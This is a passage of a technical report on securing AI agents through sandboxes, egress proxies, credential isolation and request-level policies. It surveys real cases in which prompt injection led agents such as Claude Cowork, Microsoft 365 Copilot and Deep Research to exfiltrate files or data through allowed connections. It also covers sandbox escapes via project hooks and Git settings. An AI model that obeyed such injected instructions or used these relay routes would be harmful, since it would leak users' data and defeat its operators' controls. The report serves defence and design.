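No sandbox can undo a leak, so designers try to control connections before they open and to keep valuable secrets out of the sandbox. A proxy outside the sandbox often does both. In several well-documented failures, data left through a connection that the rules allowed, without the code ever breaking out of its sandbox.

### Why files and the network both need limits

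An instruction hidden in a bug report could lead an agent to upload the private code it is working on. If the agent runs in a microVM with full internet access, it does not have to escape the microVM to do this, as Tuttle (2026) points out in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, an article for the cloud company Vercel. The same internet access could let the agent probe internal systems or attack other people's.

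Without file limits, sandboxed code can get around a network filter indirectly. Anthropic warns that code allowed to change the user's shell settings, or the folders that hold the user's programs, can plant something that another process later runs outside the sandbox. The sandbox's filter does not cover that process's network access.

Limiting either network access or credentials could have stopped the theft in Anthropic's phishing exercise, in which Claude sent out an employee's cloud credentials because the instruction came from the employee. But Claude Code's default sandbox settings might not have been enough. The command might still have been able to read the credentials unless someone had blocked access to the folder containing them, and an employee who already trusted the script might well have approved the connection to a new site. Administrators can prevent such approvals by having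 the sandbox refuse every site they have not listed.

After the exercise, Anthropic staff shared the prompt on the company's internal Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The staff added a distinctive marker to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### How an egress proxy works

Egress control limits what may leave a sandbox over the network. In the usual design, the sandbox has no direct connection to the internet, and all its traffic goes through a proxy that the code inside cannot modify. Vercel Sandbox, a service that runs code in Firecracker microVMs, puts this proxy in a firewall on the host. As Tuttle describes it, a normal encrypted connection works roughly as follows:

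1. The code looks up the address of a site. The firewall checks the site's name against the allowed list at this stage too, because a lookup can itself carry data out.
2. The code tries to connect. The host redirects the connection to the firewall, even if the program has no proxy settings.
3. The firewall reads the site's name from the opening message, which is not yet encrypted, and checks it against the list. It also checks the numerical address against allowed and forbidden ranges.
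4. If both checks pass, the firewall connects to the site and passes the encrypted data through without reading it.

Rules based on domain names are more precise for cloud services, since a service may change its IP address often or share one with unrelated sites. Rules based on IP address ranges are better for blocking a company's private network.

As with Sandlock, the rules can also change during a task, for example to remove access to a package registry once the agent has installed its software.

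Claude Code's proxy makes a similar check on the hostname the program supplies, also without decrypting the traffic. Anthropic acknowledges that code may be able to reach a different host by giving an approved name. It also warns against allowing a broad site such as github.com, where anyone can have an account and code can send data out through an ordinary upload.

A company can use a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic, but the sandbox then has to trust the proxy's certificate, and the proxy handles all of that traffic unencrypted. Vercel decrypts traffic only for sites where a rule requires it, using a certificate authority that it creates for each sandbox and discards afterwards. For those sites, the firewall can allow some kinds of request and block others.

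### The Cowork file upload

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work. It runs code in a virtual machine, and its proxy let that code reach only a short list of sites. The list included the address of Anthropic's API, which programs use to access Claude, because Cowork cannot function without it.

In January 2026, two days after Cowork's release, the security firm PromptArmor showed that an attacker could steal files through this address alone. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a demonstration in which a user gave Cowork a folder of confidential property records and a document with hidden instructions. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded a file to the attacker's Anthropic account, using an access key from the document. Cowork never asked for approval. The demonstration used Claude Haiku, a small model, but a similar attack also worked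 against the larger Opus 4.5.

The proxy checked where the request was going but not whose account would receive the file. Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a set of destinations that Claude could safely contact. It now calls an allowlist a "capability grant", since each entry lets the code use every function available at that address. Here, the grant included uploading files to any Anthropic account. Keeping the user's credentials out of the virtual machine did not help, because the attacker had brought in a different credential.

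Anthropic's fix is a second proxy that intercepts traffic to the API and passes only requests carrying the token issued to the session's virtual machine, so it rejects a key from anywhere else. The proxy also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the sender's behalf.

This second proxy runs inside the virtual machine because a request from Cowork looks the same to Anthropic's servers as one from any other customer's program. Code that gained full control of the virtual machine could presumably interfere with the proxy more easily than if the proxy ran on the host.

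Anthropic had heard about the weakness before Cowork existed. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes how the researcher Johann Rehberger found it in the code-running feature of the claude.ai chat service and reported it on 25 October 2025. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, calling it a model safety issue. Five days later, the company said this had been a mistake and such reports were in scope. The feature's default setting was meant to allow access to "package managers only", but its published list of allowed sites included Anthropic's API.

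Rehberger had suggested that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account, which is close to what Anthropic eventually did. According to PromptArmor, though, the company had not fixed the weakness by the time Cowork launched. Treating the report as a question about the model's behaviour overlooked a flaw that a programmer could repair. Better training would make Claude refuse more of these uploads, but a check on the token blocks them even when Claude attempts them.

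### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot had a comparable weakness a year earlier. Copilot answers employees' questions using the emails and files they can access, including emails from strangers. In January 2025, researchers at the firm Aim Security found that a single email could make Copilot leak internal data, a flaw they named EchoLeak. When the employee who received the email later asked about something confidential, Copilot could retrieve the email along with the company's documents and follow the instructions in the email. Its reply would contain an image link with confidential data in the address. The employee's software loaded images automatically, so the data leaked without the employee clicking anything.

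Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain how the attack got past three defences:

| Defence | What it checked | What it did not check |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Whether incoming text looked like an attack on the model | Harmful instructions worded as an ordinary business request |
| Link filter | Outside links written in the usual format | The same links in a less common format |
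| Image policy | Whether the image's address belonged to an approved domain | Whether a service at that domain would fetch content from somewhere else |

The first two defences had to recognise bad text, and they missed other ways of writing the same thing, as did the command denylists that Chen and Lin tested. The image policy blocked direct connections to the attacker's server however the text was worded. But its approved domains included a Microsoft Teams service that fetched outside pages on request, so Microsoft's server sent the data to the attacker.

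Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its servers in May 2025, before Aim Security published it on 11 June, and customers did not have to do anything. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft also began removing certain links and images from outside content. This blocks the format the researchers used, but Copilot still needs to read outside email to be useful. Reddy and Gujral recommend marking such text as external and telling the model not to follow commands in it. This defense still relies on the model to comply, whereas a limit on which services may fetch outside pages would not.

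A related flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email could lead the agent to collect data from the inbox and send it to an attacker by visiting a URL that contained the data. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. The agent browsed from OpenAI's servers, so a proxy on the user's computer could not have blocked the visit.

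### The Vercel Sandbox flaw

In October 2026, the security start-up AIR reported that data could get past Vercel's firewall in a similarly indirect way. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) explains that when an approved server processed a digital certificate, code in the sandbox could make it contact an unapproved server and pass information along. The firewall checked the sandbox's legitimate connection to the approved server, but had no control over the connection that server made next.

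AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman told Smalley that Vercel needed time to patch the flaw because it did not yet know how. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. AIR found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw but could not rule it out.

Vercel had already taken this kind of failure seriously. In August, Tuttle had warned that a trusted package service could become a relay, and listed other openings, such as an empty allowlist that permits everything. Vercel (2026) then offered researchers up to $1 million in total for breaking the sandbox, and rightly counted getting past the firewall as a break even if the microVM held. AIR's report, about six weeks after the contest closed, showed that a route still remained.

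GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) states the general problem: an allowlist gives the code inside a sandbox the reach of any destination it can take over. OpenAI met this in July 2026, when a package service on a test environment's allowlist became a route to the internet. For a company that runs such a service, GitLab recommends four precautions:

- Block functions that ordinary clients never use, such as administration and the renewal of access tokens.
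- Let the service itself connect only to the registries it needs.
- Watch for unusual traffic, such as long connections or large outgoing transfers.
- Protect any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it faced the public internet.

These precautions work only on servers that the company controls. The company can't stop a public site on its allowlist from fetching pages for anyone, so it can only limit the requests the sandbox can send to that site or leave the site off the list.

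### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

Most online services accept an API key from anyone who has a copy. If the key is in a file or setting inside the sandbox, every program there can read it, and anyone who steals it can keep using it after the sandbox is deleted. Many products therefore keep the key on the host. The agent sends its request with a placeholder or no key, and a proxy adds the real key before forwarding the request to the service.

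The code can then use the key but not copy it. However, a hijacked agent can still send harmful requests, and the proxy will attach the key to those too. Vercel lets the developer restrict these requests by type and path, so that generated code might submit results to a service but not read anything else there. The key should also have few permissions, since a path rule may contain mistakes.

Docker Sandboxes uses the placeholder design, and a flaw in it shows how much the keys' safety depends on where the proxy sends them. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, which the researcher Peyton Kennedy published on 30 November 2026, describes how an attacker could obtain keys that never entered the sandbox. A developer can install a third-party kit, which is a packaged agent configuration that lists the sites that should receive each key. The developer approves the list once, and Docker records the approved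 sites.

The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API Keys* (2026) reports that the proxy never checked that record. It checked only that the developer had approved the kit's use of the service, such as Anthropic, and then sent the key to whatever site the current version of the kit named. A later update could therefore redirect the key to another site without prompting the developer again. The approval remained in effect after the developer deleted the sandbox, and the log listed the connection as allowed but did not show that it carried a key.

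The failure was in the proxy's rule about where to send secrets; the microVM was not breached. Docker assumed that a kit would still name the sites the developer had approved. Docker introduced the flaw in September with the consent system meant to control the keys, and fixed it in version 0.55.0 on the day of Kennedy's report. Kennedy tested it only with a dummy key, and nobody has reported a real attack. An attack could have done wide damage because Docker by default shares a stored key among all the sandboxes on a machine.

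Short-lived tokens with narrow permissions reduce the harm if a credential leaks. A token might allow changes to one repository for one hour, while a developer's personal key might cover every repository for a year. In Cowork, the user's credentials stay in the host's password store, and the virtual machine receives a token with fewer permissions for that session. Anthropic can cancel that token without logging the user out. PORTICO applies the same idea within a task by making permissions expire.

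Vercel offers another way to issue such tokens. Its firewall can forward selected requests to a proxy that the customer runs, along with a signed statement of which team, project and sandbox sent them. The proxy can check this statement and exchange it for a credential that permits only the current job. The sandbox never holds a lasting secret, but the customer has to write the exchange rules correctly.

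### Whose identity the agent uses

Even a narrow token has to be issued to some identity, and many agents use their user's. This is easy to set up and lets the agent do anything the user could, but that includes any damage the user's access allows. A service's logs also may not show whether the user or the agent deleted a file.

If the agent has its own account, a company can give it fewer rights, log its actions separately and shut it off without affecting anyone else, but someone has to choose and maintain those rights. An agent that serves several people can also become a confused deputy. For example, if its account can read the salary files, an employee who isn't allowed to read them could ask the agent to do so. To prevent this, the service that stores the files has to identify both the agent and the person it is acting for.

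Rashidi describes two proposals for carrying this information. One extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, which many websites use for logins, to give agents their own credentials. It works with existing login systems and turns permissions that a user states in ordinary language into auditable access rules. The other binds each permission cryptographically to the context in which it was issued. Its analysis shows that if one agent in a chain of delegation cannot prove its authority, no service can verify the agents after it.

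Anthropic considers the choice open and suggests the answer may be a mixture. Cowork already combines elements of both, because the session's token comes from the user's authority but has its own limits and can end separately.

### Limiting a browser agent by its web requests

An agent that operates a user's browser usually has full access to the email, shopping and other accounts the user has already logged in to there. Limiting the agent to a list of allowed sites gives little protection, because an agent allowed to visit a shop to compare prices can also buy things, and one allowed to read a code-hosting site can also delete projects.

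A policy gate also has trouble with browser agents. Other agents call tools with clear names, such as one for sending an email, but a browser agent clicks on a point on the screen. The same click might open a message or delete it, depending on the page. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent could easily get around even a ban on navigating to a particular site by searching for the site and clicking on the result.

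Their system, ceLLMate, ignores the clicks and checks the web requests that the browser sends, since an action that changes something on a website normally has to reach the site's server. It works in four steps:

1. The website's developers publish an "agent sitemap", which matches web requests to named actions such as viewing a cart or placing an order.
2. The developers or another trusted party write policies for these actions. A policy can allow an action, forbid it or set a condition, such as a maximum price.
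3. A language model reads the user's request and picks the narrowest policies that would let the agent complete it. The model does not read any web pages at this stage, so text on them cannot influence the choice. The user then reviews the policies.
4. A browser extension checks each request against the policies and blocks what they do not permit.

Suppose the user asks for a coffee maker that costs no more than $50. ceLLMate's extension reads the total from the checkout page and blocks the order if the total is over $50. An agent could still place two orders of $49, so ceLLMate can also count orders and allow only one.

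Meng and colleagues tested how accurately three models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, chose policies for 209 tasks on shopping, travel and code-hosting sites. The models chose exactly the right set at least 94% of the time in each category. They did less well when they also had to fill in values such as a price limit. On the 32 shopping tasks that required this, GPT-5.1 got 27 right and Claude Opus 4.5 got 31. Some errors gave the agent too little access and others too much. The user might catch the second kind during review, unless approval fatigue sets in.

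To test ceLLMate's enforcement, Meng and colleagues assumed that an attacker had fully taken over the agent. They wrote 12 scripts that attempted attacks on the code-hosting site GitLab, such as stealing access tokens or deleting projects, while the policies allowed only reading and writing issues (reports of bugs and requests). ceLLMate blocked all 12. This is stronger evidence than a low attack success rate because it does not depend on how well a model resists injection. But every attack needed an action that the policies forbade, so the test shows that ceLLMate enforces its policies but provides little evidence about attacks that use only allowed actions.

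An agent with permission to comment on issues could still post private data in a comment. Unlike CaMeL and FIDES, ceLLMate does not track where the text in a request came from, so it cannot distinguish such a comment from a normal one. Rashidi notes that nobody has compared isolation systems such as ceLLMate with permission systems such as PORTICO or SEAgent on the same attacks, so it is unclear how much combining them would add.

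ceLLMate adds only a small delay for an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model to respond. A series of 11 page visits took 13.93 seconds without ceLLMate, 14.94 seconds (7.25% longer) with ceLLMate and a sitemap of 100 entries, and 16.02 seconds (15% longer) with 300 entries.

Adoption is a bigger obstacle. Meng and colleagues wrote their GitLab sitemap by hand, covering 51 functions, and each website would need its own sitemap and have to keep it up to date. If a sitemap omits an action, the system does not change the agent's access to that action. The system also does not cover WebSockets, continuous connections that many sites use for live updates, because the messages often have formats that only the site's own software can interpret.

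## How do shipped products arrange these layers, and what does isolation cost?

A shipped agent combines a sandbox, a policy gate, network limits and credential protection, and its maker must decide how much to rely on each. Anthropic has made that choice for its chat service claude.ai, its coding agent Claude Code and its office agent Claude Cowork. These products differ mainly in what they require of their users. Anthropic recommends matching the strength of isolation to the user's ability to judge what the agent is about to do.

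### Three Anthropic designs

| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork, first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent loop runs | Anthropic's servers | The developer's computer, outside the sandbox | A virtual machine on the user's computer |
| Where the agent's code runs | A gVisor container that lasts for one session | A process sandbox, if someone has enabled it | The same virtual machine |
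| What holds the authority | Anthropic's servers | The harness, which has the developer's own access | The host, which shares folders and keeps the credentials |
| What the user must judge | No commands | Whether a shell command is safe | Which folder to share |
| Blast radius, according to Anthropic | The container | The local workspace | The shared folder |

On claude.ai, Claude can run code and create files, but it cannot reach the user's computer, and its workspace disappears after the session. This leaves Anthropic with the ordinary problem of protecting its own servers and keeping customers apart. Most of the security work before launch went into network settings, logins between internal services, and the software that manages the containers. Anthropic had built these newer parts around gVisor and seccomp, which needed less review because they had already withstood years of attacks.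 The container limits damage only from code running inside it. claude.ai can also call connectors to outside services, where the possible damage depends on the access the user has granted.

Claude Code's harness runs outside the sandbox and decides whether to sandbox each command, so a persuasive injection or a tired user can cause a command to run without one. Anthropic accepts this risk because most users are developers, who can read shell commands and already install untrusted packages several times a week. But most of the paid testers in Anthropic's own experiment approved a dangerous command, and a command approved outside the sandbox can reach far beyond the workspace.

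Cowork's users often cannot read shell commands, so Anthropic gave the first version a boundary that nobody could waive during a session. Claude worked in its own Linux virtual machine, which ran on the virtualization software built into macOS and Windows, and could access only the folder the user had chosen and a folder of Claude settings. Two of the design's six isolation mechanisms work outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they would hold even if an attacker took full control inside the virtual machine.

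Cowork can share a folder as read-only, as writable, or as writable without permission to delete. The last option would have prevented several agents from deleting the password backup in the tests by Qu and colleagues, though they could still have overwritten it. The software that checks file paths also has to follow symbolic links, which are files that point to another location, before deciding whether to allow a path. Otherwise a link inside the shared folder could lead to files outside it.

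### Where to put the agent loop

In Cowork's first version, the agent loop ran inside the virtual machine as an ordinary Linux user. No process outside the virtual machine could grant Claude an exception, so an attacker could not trick one into doing so. But if the virtual machine failed to start, the user had no agent, even to help diagnose the error. Anthropic therefore moved the loop onto the host and left only code execution in the virtual machine. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, the local version's file and web tools keep working when the virtual machine fails, while shell commands return "workspace unavailable".

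Anthropic argues that moving the loop to the host had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still confines all the code that Claude runs. That is reasonable for code, but Claude's tools for reading and writing files and fetching web pages also moved to the host, where the application's permission rules now limit them. A bug in those rules could expose files that were never in the first version's virtual machine, and Anthropic has published no measurement of this added risk.

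Anthropic made the same move in Managed Agents, a service that runs long tasks for other companies, and the old design had more serious problems there. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that the harness, the session's log and the sandbox originally shared one container:

- If the container failed, the session was lost.
- Engineers could not easily tell a bug in the harness from a network fault or a dead container. Opening a shell inside to investigate was rarely acceptable, because the container often held customers' data.
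- Credentials sat beside the code that Claude generated. An injection only had to persuade Claude to read its own environment, and the stolen tokens could then start new sessions without restrictions.

Anthropic did not rely on limiting the tokens' permissions because it did not want to guess what an increasingly capable model could do with them. The harness now runs outside the container and calls it like any other tool. If the container fails, the harness reports an error to Claude, which can request a new container. When Claude uses an MCP tool, a proxy receives a token for the session, fetches the real credential from a vault and contacts the service. Neither the sandbox nor the harness receives that credential.

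The new design was also faster, because a session no longer waits for a container it may never use. Anthropic reports that the median wait for the first word of a response fell by about 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait fell by more than 90%. A local product might gain less, since these figures come from a hosted service that had been creating a container for every session.

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion. In April 2026, it added sandboxes to its toolkit for building agents and separated them from the harness, the software in charge of the agent, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* (2026). OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* says running the harness inside the sandbox is convenient for prototypes, but warns that this puts it within the same boundary as the model's code. OpenAI's *Migrate a Legacy Codebase with Sandbox Agents* recommends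 keeping the harness, MCP servers, credentials, policy and audit records in a trusted process on the host. The sandbox receives only the files for the current task and the tools to work on them.

Cowork has since put the loop and the code back together, in one temporary sandbox per cloud session. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026) dates the change to July 2026, when Cowork began to run on Anthropic's infrastructure by default, although existing desktop installations can still run locally. The cloud version avoids the worst problems of the old Managed Agents design because its important controls stay outside the sandbox. A proxy that the sandbox cannot reconfigure handles all outgoing traffic, and Anthropic's servers make the connector calls, so the connectors' tokens never enter the sandbox. The only credentials inside are session tokens that expire within hours.

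A cloud session opens a file on the user's computer by sending a request to the Claude desktop app, which checks it against the user's permissions and the list of connected folders. The app is therefore a privileged component outside the sandbox, even though the agent loop runs inside. Cowork's history suggests that where the loop runs matters less than the location of the credentials and of any component that can grant more access.

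### Codex and Copilot

The cloud version of OpenAI's Codex protects secrets by splitting its work into two phases. During setup, the container has network access and any secrets it needs to install the project's dependencies. Codex then removes the secrets and starts the agent, which works offline unless the user has enabled internet access. If the agent follows an injected instruction in this second phase, it has no configured secrets to leak and, by default, no connection through which to send the code. However, a malicious package could run during setup, when the secrets and the network are both available. This arrangement also does not work for an agent that needs a credential during its task, for example to query a live database.

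Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub runs its Copilot cloud agent in a temporary environment on GitHub Actions, a service for building and testing software. According to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, the agent can read the repository but can push its work only to a limited set of branches. The user's main task is to review the pull request, the set of changes the agent proposes. The worst case is therefore that the reviewer accepts a harmful change or that data leaks through the network.

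A firewall limits Copilot's agent to GitHub's own services and a recommended list of sites, mostly sources of software packages. If it blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request with the address and the command responsible. But GitHub says the firewall covers only processes the agent starts through its Bash tool, not MCP servers or setup steps, and warns that sophisticated attacks may get past it.

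For agents on a user's computer, Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes MXC (Microsoft Execution Containers), a system that lets developers write one policy and choose how strongly to isolate the agent. Copilot's command-line tool uses the lightest form, process isolation. A stronger form gives the agent its own Windows session and user account, separate from the user's desktop, clipboard and keyboard. Windows can then record whether the agent or the user took each action.

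Microsoft announced the lighter forms as early previews in June 2026. The first release of the separate sessions did not support agents that need an interactive desktop, and Microsoft planned to add microVMs later. Its strongest option, Windows 365 for Agents, gives the agent a whole computer in the cloud, which a company can discard if an attacker takes it over.

### Local and remote MCP servers

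Cowork's local MCP servers also first ran inside the virtual machine. Anthropic moved them out because they were harder to audit there and because updates to the virtual machine could break the software they depended on. Some servers could not run inside at all because they needed to reach a program on the host, such as a database. Anthropic now treats them like any other user-installed software. A company's administrators decide which servers to allow and can turn them off on the devices they manage.

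This solved the practical problems, but the virtual machine no longer confines a malicious or faulty local server. Other products keep these servers in a sandbox. According to *GitHub Copilot Sandboxing*, a preview feature of Copilot's command-line tool runs local MCP servers as sandboxed processes, along with the agent's shell commands. A server that needs a database on the host would still need an exception.

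Remote MCP servers cannot attack the user's computer directly, since they run elsewhere, but they are harder to check. A company can read a local server's code and pin the version it uses, whereas the operator of a remote server can change what the server does at any time, even after the company has approved it. Anthropic keeps reviewing the connectors in its directory. It advises companies to treat all other remote servers as untrusted and to try them first with fake data, in an environment where a malicious tool could do little harm.

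Open-source code may never have been inspected. Rashidi cites a study of 1,899 open-source MCP servers that found conventional vulnerabilities in 7.2% of them. Another 5.5% showed tool poisoning, where a server's descriptions of its own tools contain malicious instructions. A separate test of seven prominent programs that connect to MCP servers found that most did not validate those descriptions.

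Some safeguards also depend on the server labeling its tools accurately. OpenAI says Codex always asks for approval before calling an MCP tool that is labeled as destructive. This can catch an agent's mistake if the label is accurate, but a malicious server could leave the label off.

### Lost features and lost visibility

The safest of these arrangements tend to remove something that users want. claude.ai has no lasting workspace. Cowork's cloud sessions cannot run local MCP servers, and they lose access to the user's files whenever the desktop app is offline. Any local file that Claude opens in a cloud session also goes to Anthropic's servers for processing.

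Keeping a workspace between sessions is more convenient but gives up some isolation. Google's managed agents let developers reuse one Linux sandbox across several interactions or start with a new one each time, according to *Lingkungan di agen terkelola*, the Indonesian edition of a Google guide. With reuse, the agent doesn't have to install the same software again. But Anthropic warns that an injection that reaches saved memory or files can return whenever the agent starts, so a new sandbox gives a cleaner recovery.

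Isolation can also hide the agent from the company that uses it. Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors employees' computers for suspicious programs and file changes. When the agent's code runs in a virtual machine, EDR detects only a single process, not the activity inside it. Security teams asked Anthropic why their tools could not monitor Cowork. The reason was that the boundary confining Claude also kept the tools out. Moving Cowork to the cloud did not help, because its sessions now run on computers that the customer's software does not cover.

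Anthropic offers event logs that administrators can collect afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, an earlier version of the company's guide, warned that Cowork activity appeared in neither the audit logs nor the Compliance API, which companies use to retrieve records of their employees' use of Claude. The API now covers Cowork, but Harmonic Security reported in September 2026 that the audit log still did not.

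Codex can record approval decisions and the results of tool calls, but it exports these logs only if someone turns the feature on. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says the company keeps logs of its own Codex use to audit what the agent did.

Logs of tool calls are a partial substitute for EDR. They may record that an agent installed a package but not what the package's scripts did next. Anthropic adds that if a poisoned tool result leads an agent to send data through a permitted service, the log contains only a successful, authorised call. The company therefore prefers to inspect tool results before the model reads them, even though this slows the agent down and misses some attacks.

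### What official guidance asks for

Government advice is more cautious than these products. On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance from six agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), tells organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. It recommends using them only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks".

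Current practice does not closely follow this advice. Anthropic routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and argues that the benefits now justify the risk if the environment limits the damage. The six agencies would presumably not consider such work low-risk. Their advice is easier to follow for an agent that sorts support requests than for one that maintains a company's software.

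The agencies illustrate their concern about access with a purchasing agent. To save effort, a company gives the agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once, when it installs the agent. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's authority to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action. A sandbox around the agent's code would do little to stop this, since the attacker uses permissions the company granted on purpose.

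The guidance therefore stresses least privilege and warns against checking permissions only when an agent starts, because an attacker can exploit an approval that is no longer valid. It also warns against long-lived keys, keys that several agents share, and weak separation between agents, which lets an attacker move from one to the next. The agencies want organisations to manage these risks within their existing security programmes instead of treating AI as a separate discipline.

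The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still deciding what to recommend on agent identity. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the paper discusses how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that act with little supervision, and proposes a project to adapt existing identity systems to them.

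The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Identiverse's description of a conference session on the results. NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* says the institute has released a summary of the comments and now reviews feedback as it arrives. For now, companies must decide for themselves whether an agent should have its own identity or use its user's.

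Rashidi notes that the software security non-profit OWASP includes "excessive agency" in its 2025 list of common risks for applications built on language models. The term means giving a system more permissions or independence than its job needs. The six agencies' warning about broad access addresses the same problem.

### No common test

Neither the products' documentation nor the research literature offers a good way to compare these designs. Rashidi's survey covers five papers on isolation systems and six on access control, and none of them tested its design against one of the other kind on a shared benchmark. A company therefore cannot look up whether a stronger sandbox or narrower permissions would stop more attacks on its agent.

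Rashidi did not search exhaustively and acknowledges that relevant comparisons may exist. Jing's test of a policy gate with and without a sandbox is a partial comparison, but it covered only one design.

Rashidi suggests testing several isolation and access-control systems against the same attacks. Two existing benchmarks could supply them. SandboxEscapeBench has deliberately weakened containers for agents to break out of, and RedCode has more than 4,000 cases that test whether agents will run risky code. No paper in the survey had used either benchmark for such a comparison.

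Most of the evidence on these trade-offs so far comes from the companies that sell the products, and they publish figures on delays and interruptions more often than on the attacks a design would stop.

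## Why do boundaries fail while the sandbox itself holds?

A coding agent has to write in the project folder, and many programs outside the sandbox read that folder. The editor loads its settings from there, Git reads its configuration, and extensions look for the tools the project uses. Some of these files name programs to run. If the agent writes such a file and a program outside the sandbox acts on it, the agent's command runs with the developer's full access, even though the sandbox worked as designed. A trust handoff occurs when a component outside the sandbox runs or relies on something the agent produced.

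The editor is another confused deputy. It has the developer's authority and treats the project's settings as if the developer or a colleague wrote them. That was usually true before agents began editing projects while reading text from strangers.

Researchers at the security firm Pillar Security spent several months looking for such failures in Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, describe seven findings and sort them into four classes:

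| Class | Product | What happened outside the sandbox | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denylist that missed an operating-system feature | Antigravity | macOS started a program for the agent | Google lowered the severity |
| Project settings that are really code | Antigravity | The editor ran a task the agent had written | Google lowered the severity |
| Project settings that are really code | Cursor | Cursor ran a hook the agent had written | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
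| Project settings that are really code | Cursor | An extension ran a Python interpreter the agent had changed | Fixed |
| Project settings that are really code | Cursor | A Git extension obeyed settings the agent had written | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Command judged by name alone | Codex | A supposedly read-only Git command wrote a file | Fixed in version 0.95.0 |
| Powerful local service | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Docker acted for the agent with access the agent lacked | Only Cursor treated it as a flaw to fix |

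Pillar sells software that monitors these handoffs on developers' computers, so it has a commercial reason to present them as a large, unsolved problem. The vendors' patches and advisories confirm most of the individual flaws, but they don't support Pillar's prediction of "thousands more".

### A denylist that missed part of macOS

Antigravity confined terminal commands on macOS with Seatbelt, which Claude Code and Codex also use. Its Seatbelt profile allowed everything except known dangers, rather than blocking everything except what the agent needed. Lisichkin (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 1*, found that the profile left open an operating-system feature that code could use to make macOS start a program outside the sandbox. Apple had patched a similar escape in 2023, but the patch gave no protection under such a permissive profile.

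Both the profile and the command denylists that Chen and Lin tested depended on listing every dangerous operation. Lisichkin proposes making the profile deny by default. That takes more work, because a developer may spend days finding which missing permission makes a program hang, but a forgotten entry then breaks a feature instead of exposing the host.

### Project settings that are really code

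Cursor supports hooks written in Claude Code's settings format. An agent inside Cursor's sandbox could write such a hook into the project, and Cursor ran the hook's command on the host when the agent's turn ended. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* (2026), Cursor didn't ask for dedicated approval first. (CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities.) GitHub rated the flaw's severity at 8.5 out of 10, and Cursor fixed it in version 3.0.0.

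The sandbox controlled the commands the agent ran, but the hook reached the host by another path. Cohen (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, blames a common habit of treating support for another product's format as harmless, even though a command is equally dangerous in either format. Cohen recommends an approval prompt that shows both the command and the file it came from. Cohen's preferred fix is to run hooks under the same sandbox and policy as the agent's own commands, which does not depend on a tired user reading another prompt.

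Protecting particular files is difficult because the same settings can exist under different names. MITRE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026) records that before version 2.5 of Cursor, an agent could write to Git's settings, including hooks that Git would later run automatically. Cursor fixed that flaw, but Pillar's researchers found that its path-based rules missed Git data stored in a folder with a name other than *.git*. Cursor fixed this second flaw in version 3.0.0.

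Even searching for a program can involve running it. In another of Pillar's findings, a Cursor extension searched the project for Python interpreters and ran one that the agent had altered. The extension's developers had treated this search as a harmless preliminary step.

Attackers already use project settings to target developers. Google Cloud describes a malicious task file for Cursor in a folder labeled as a coding challenge. Security engines failed to detect the file for several days, and Google linked it to a hacking group it tracks. Attackers could have written the file without an agent, so this case shows that they exploit programs that read project settings, but not that they have used an agent to plant those settings.

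### A command that looked safe by name

Codex had a list of commands it could run outside the sandbox without approval, including several Git commands that normally only display information. Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 5*, found that one of them could also write a file, depending on its arguments. A prompt-injected agent could use it to change Git's settings so that a later Git command, also on the list, would start an attacker's program. Codex treated a command's name as enough to determine its effect, and no other check examined the command because the sandbox and the approval system both relied on the list.

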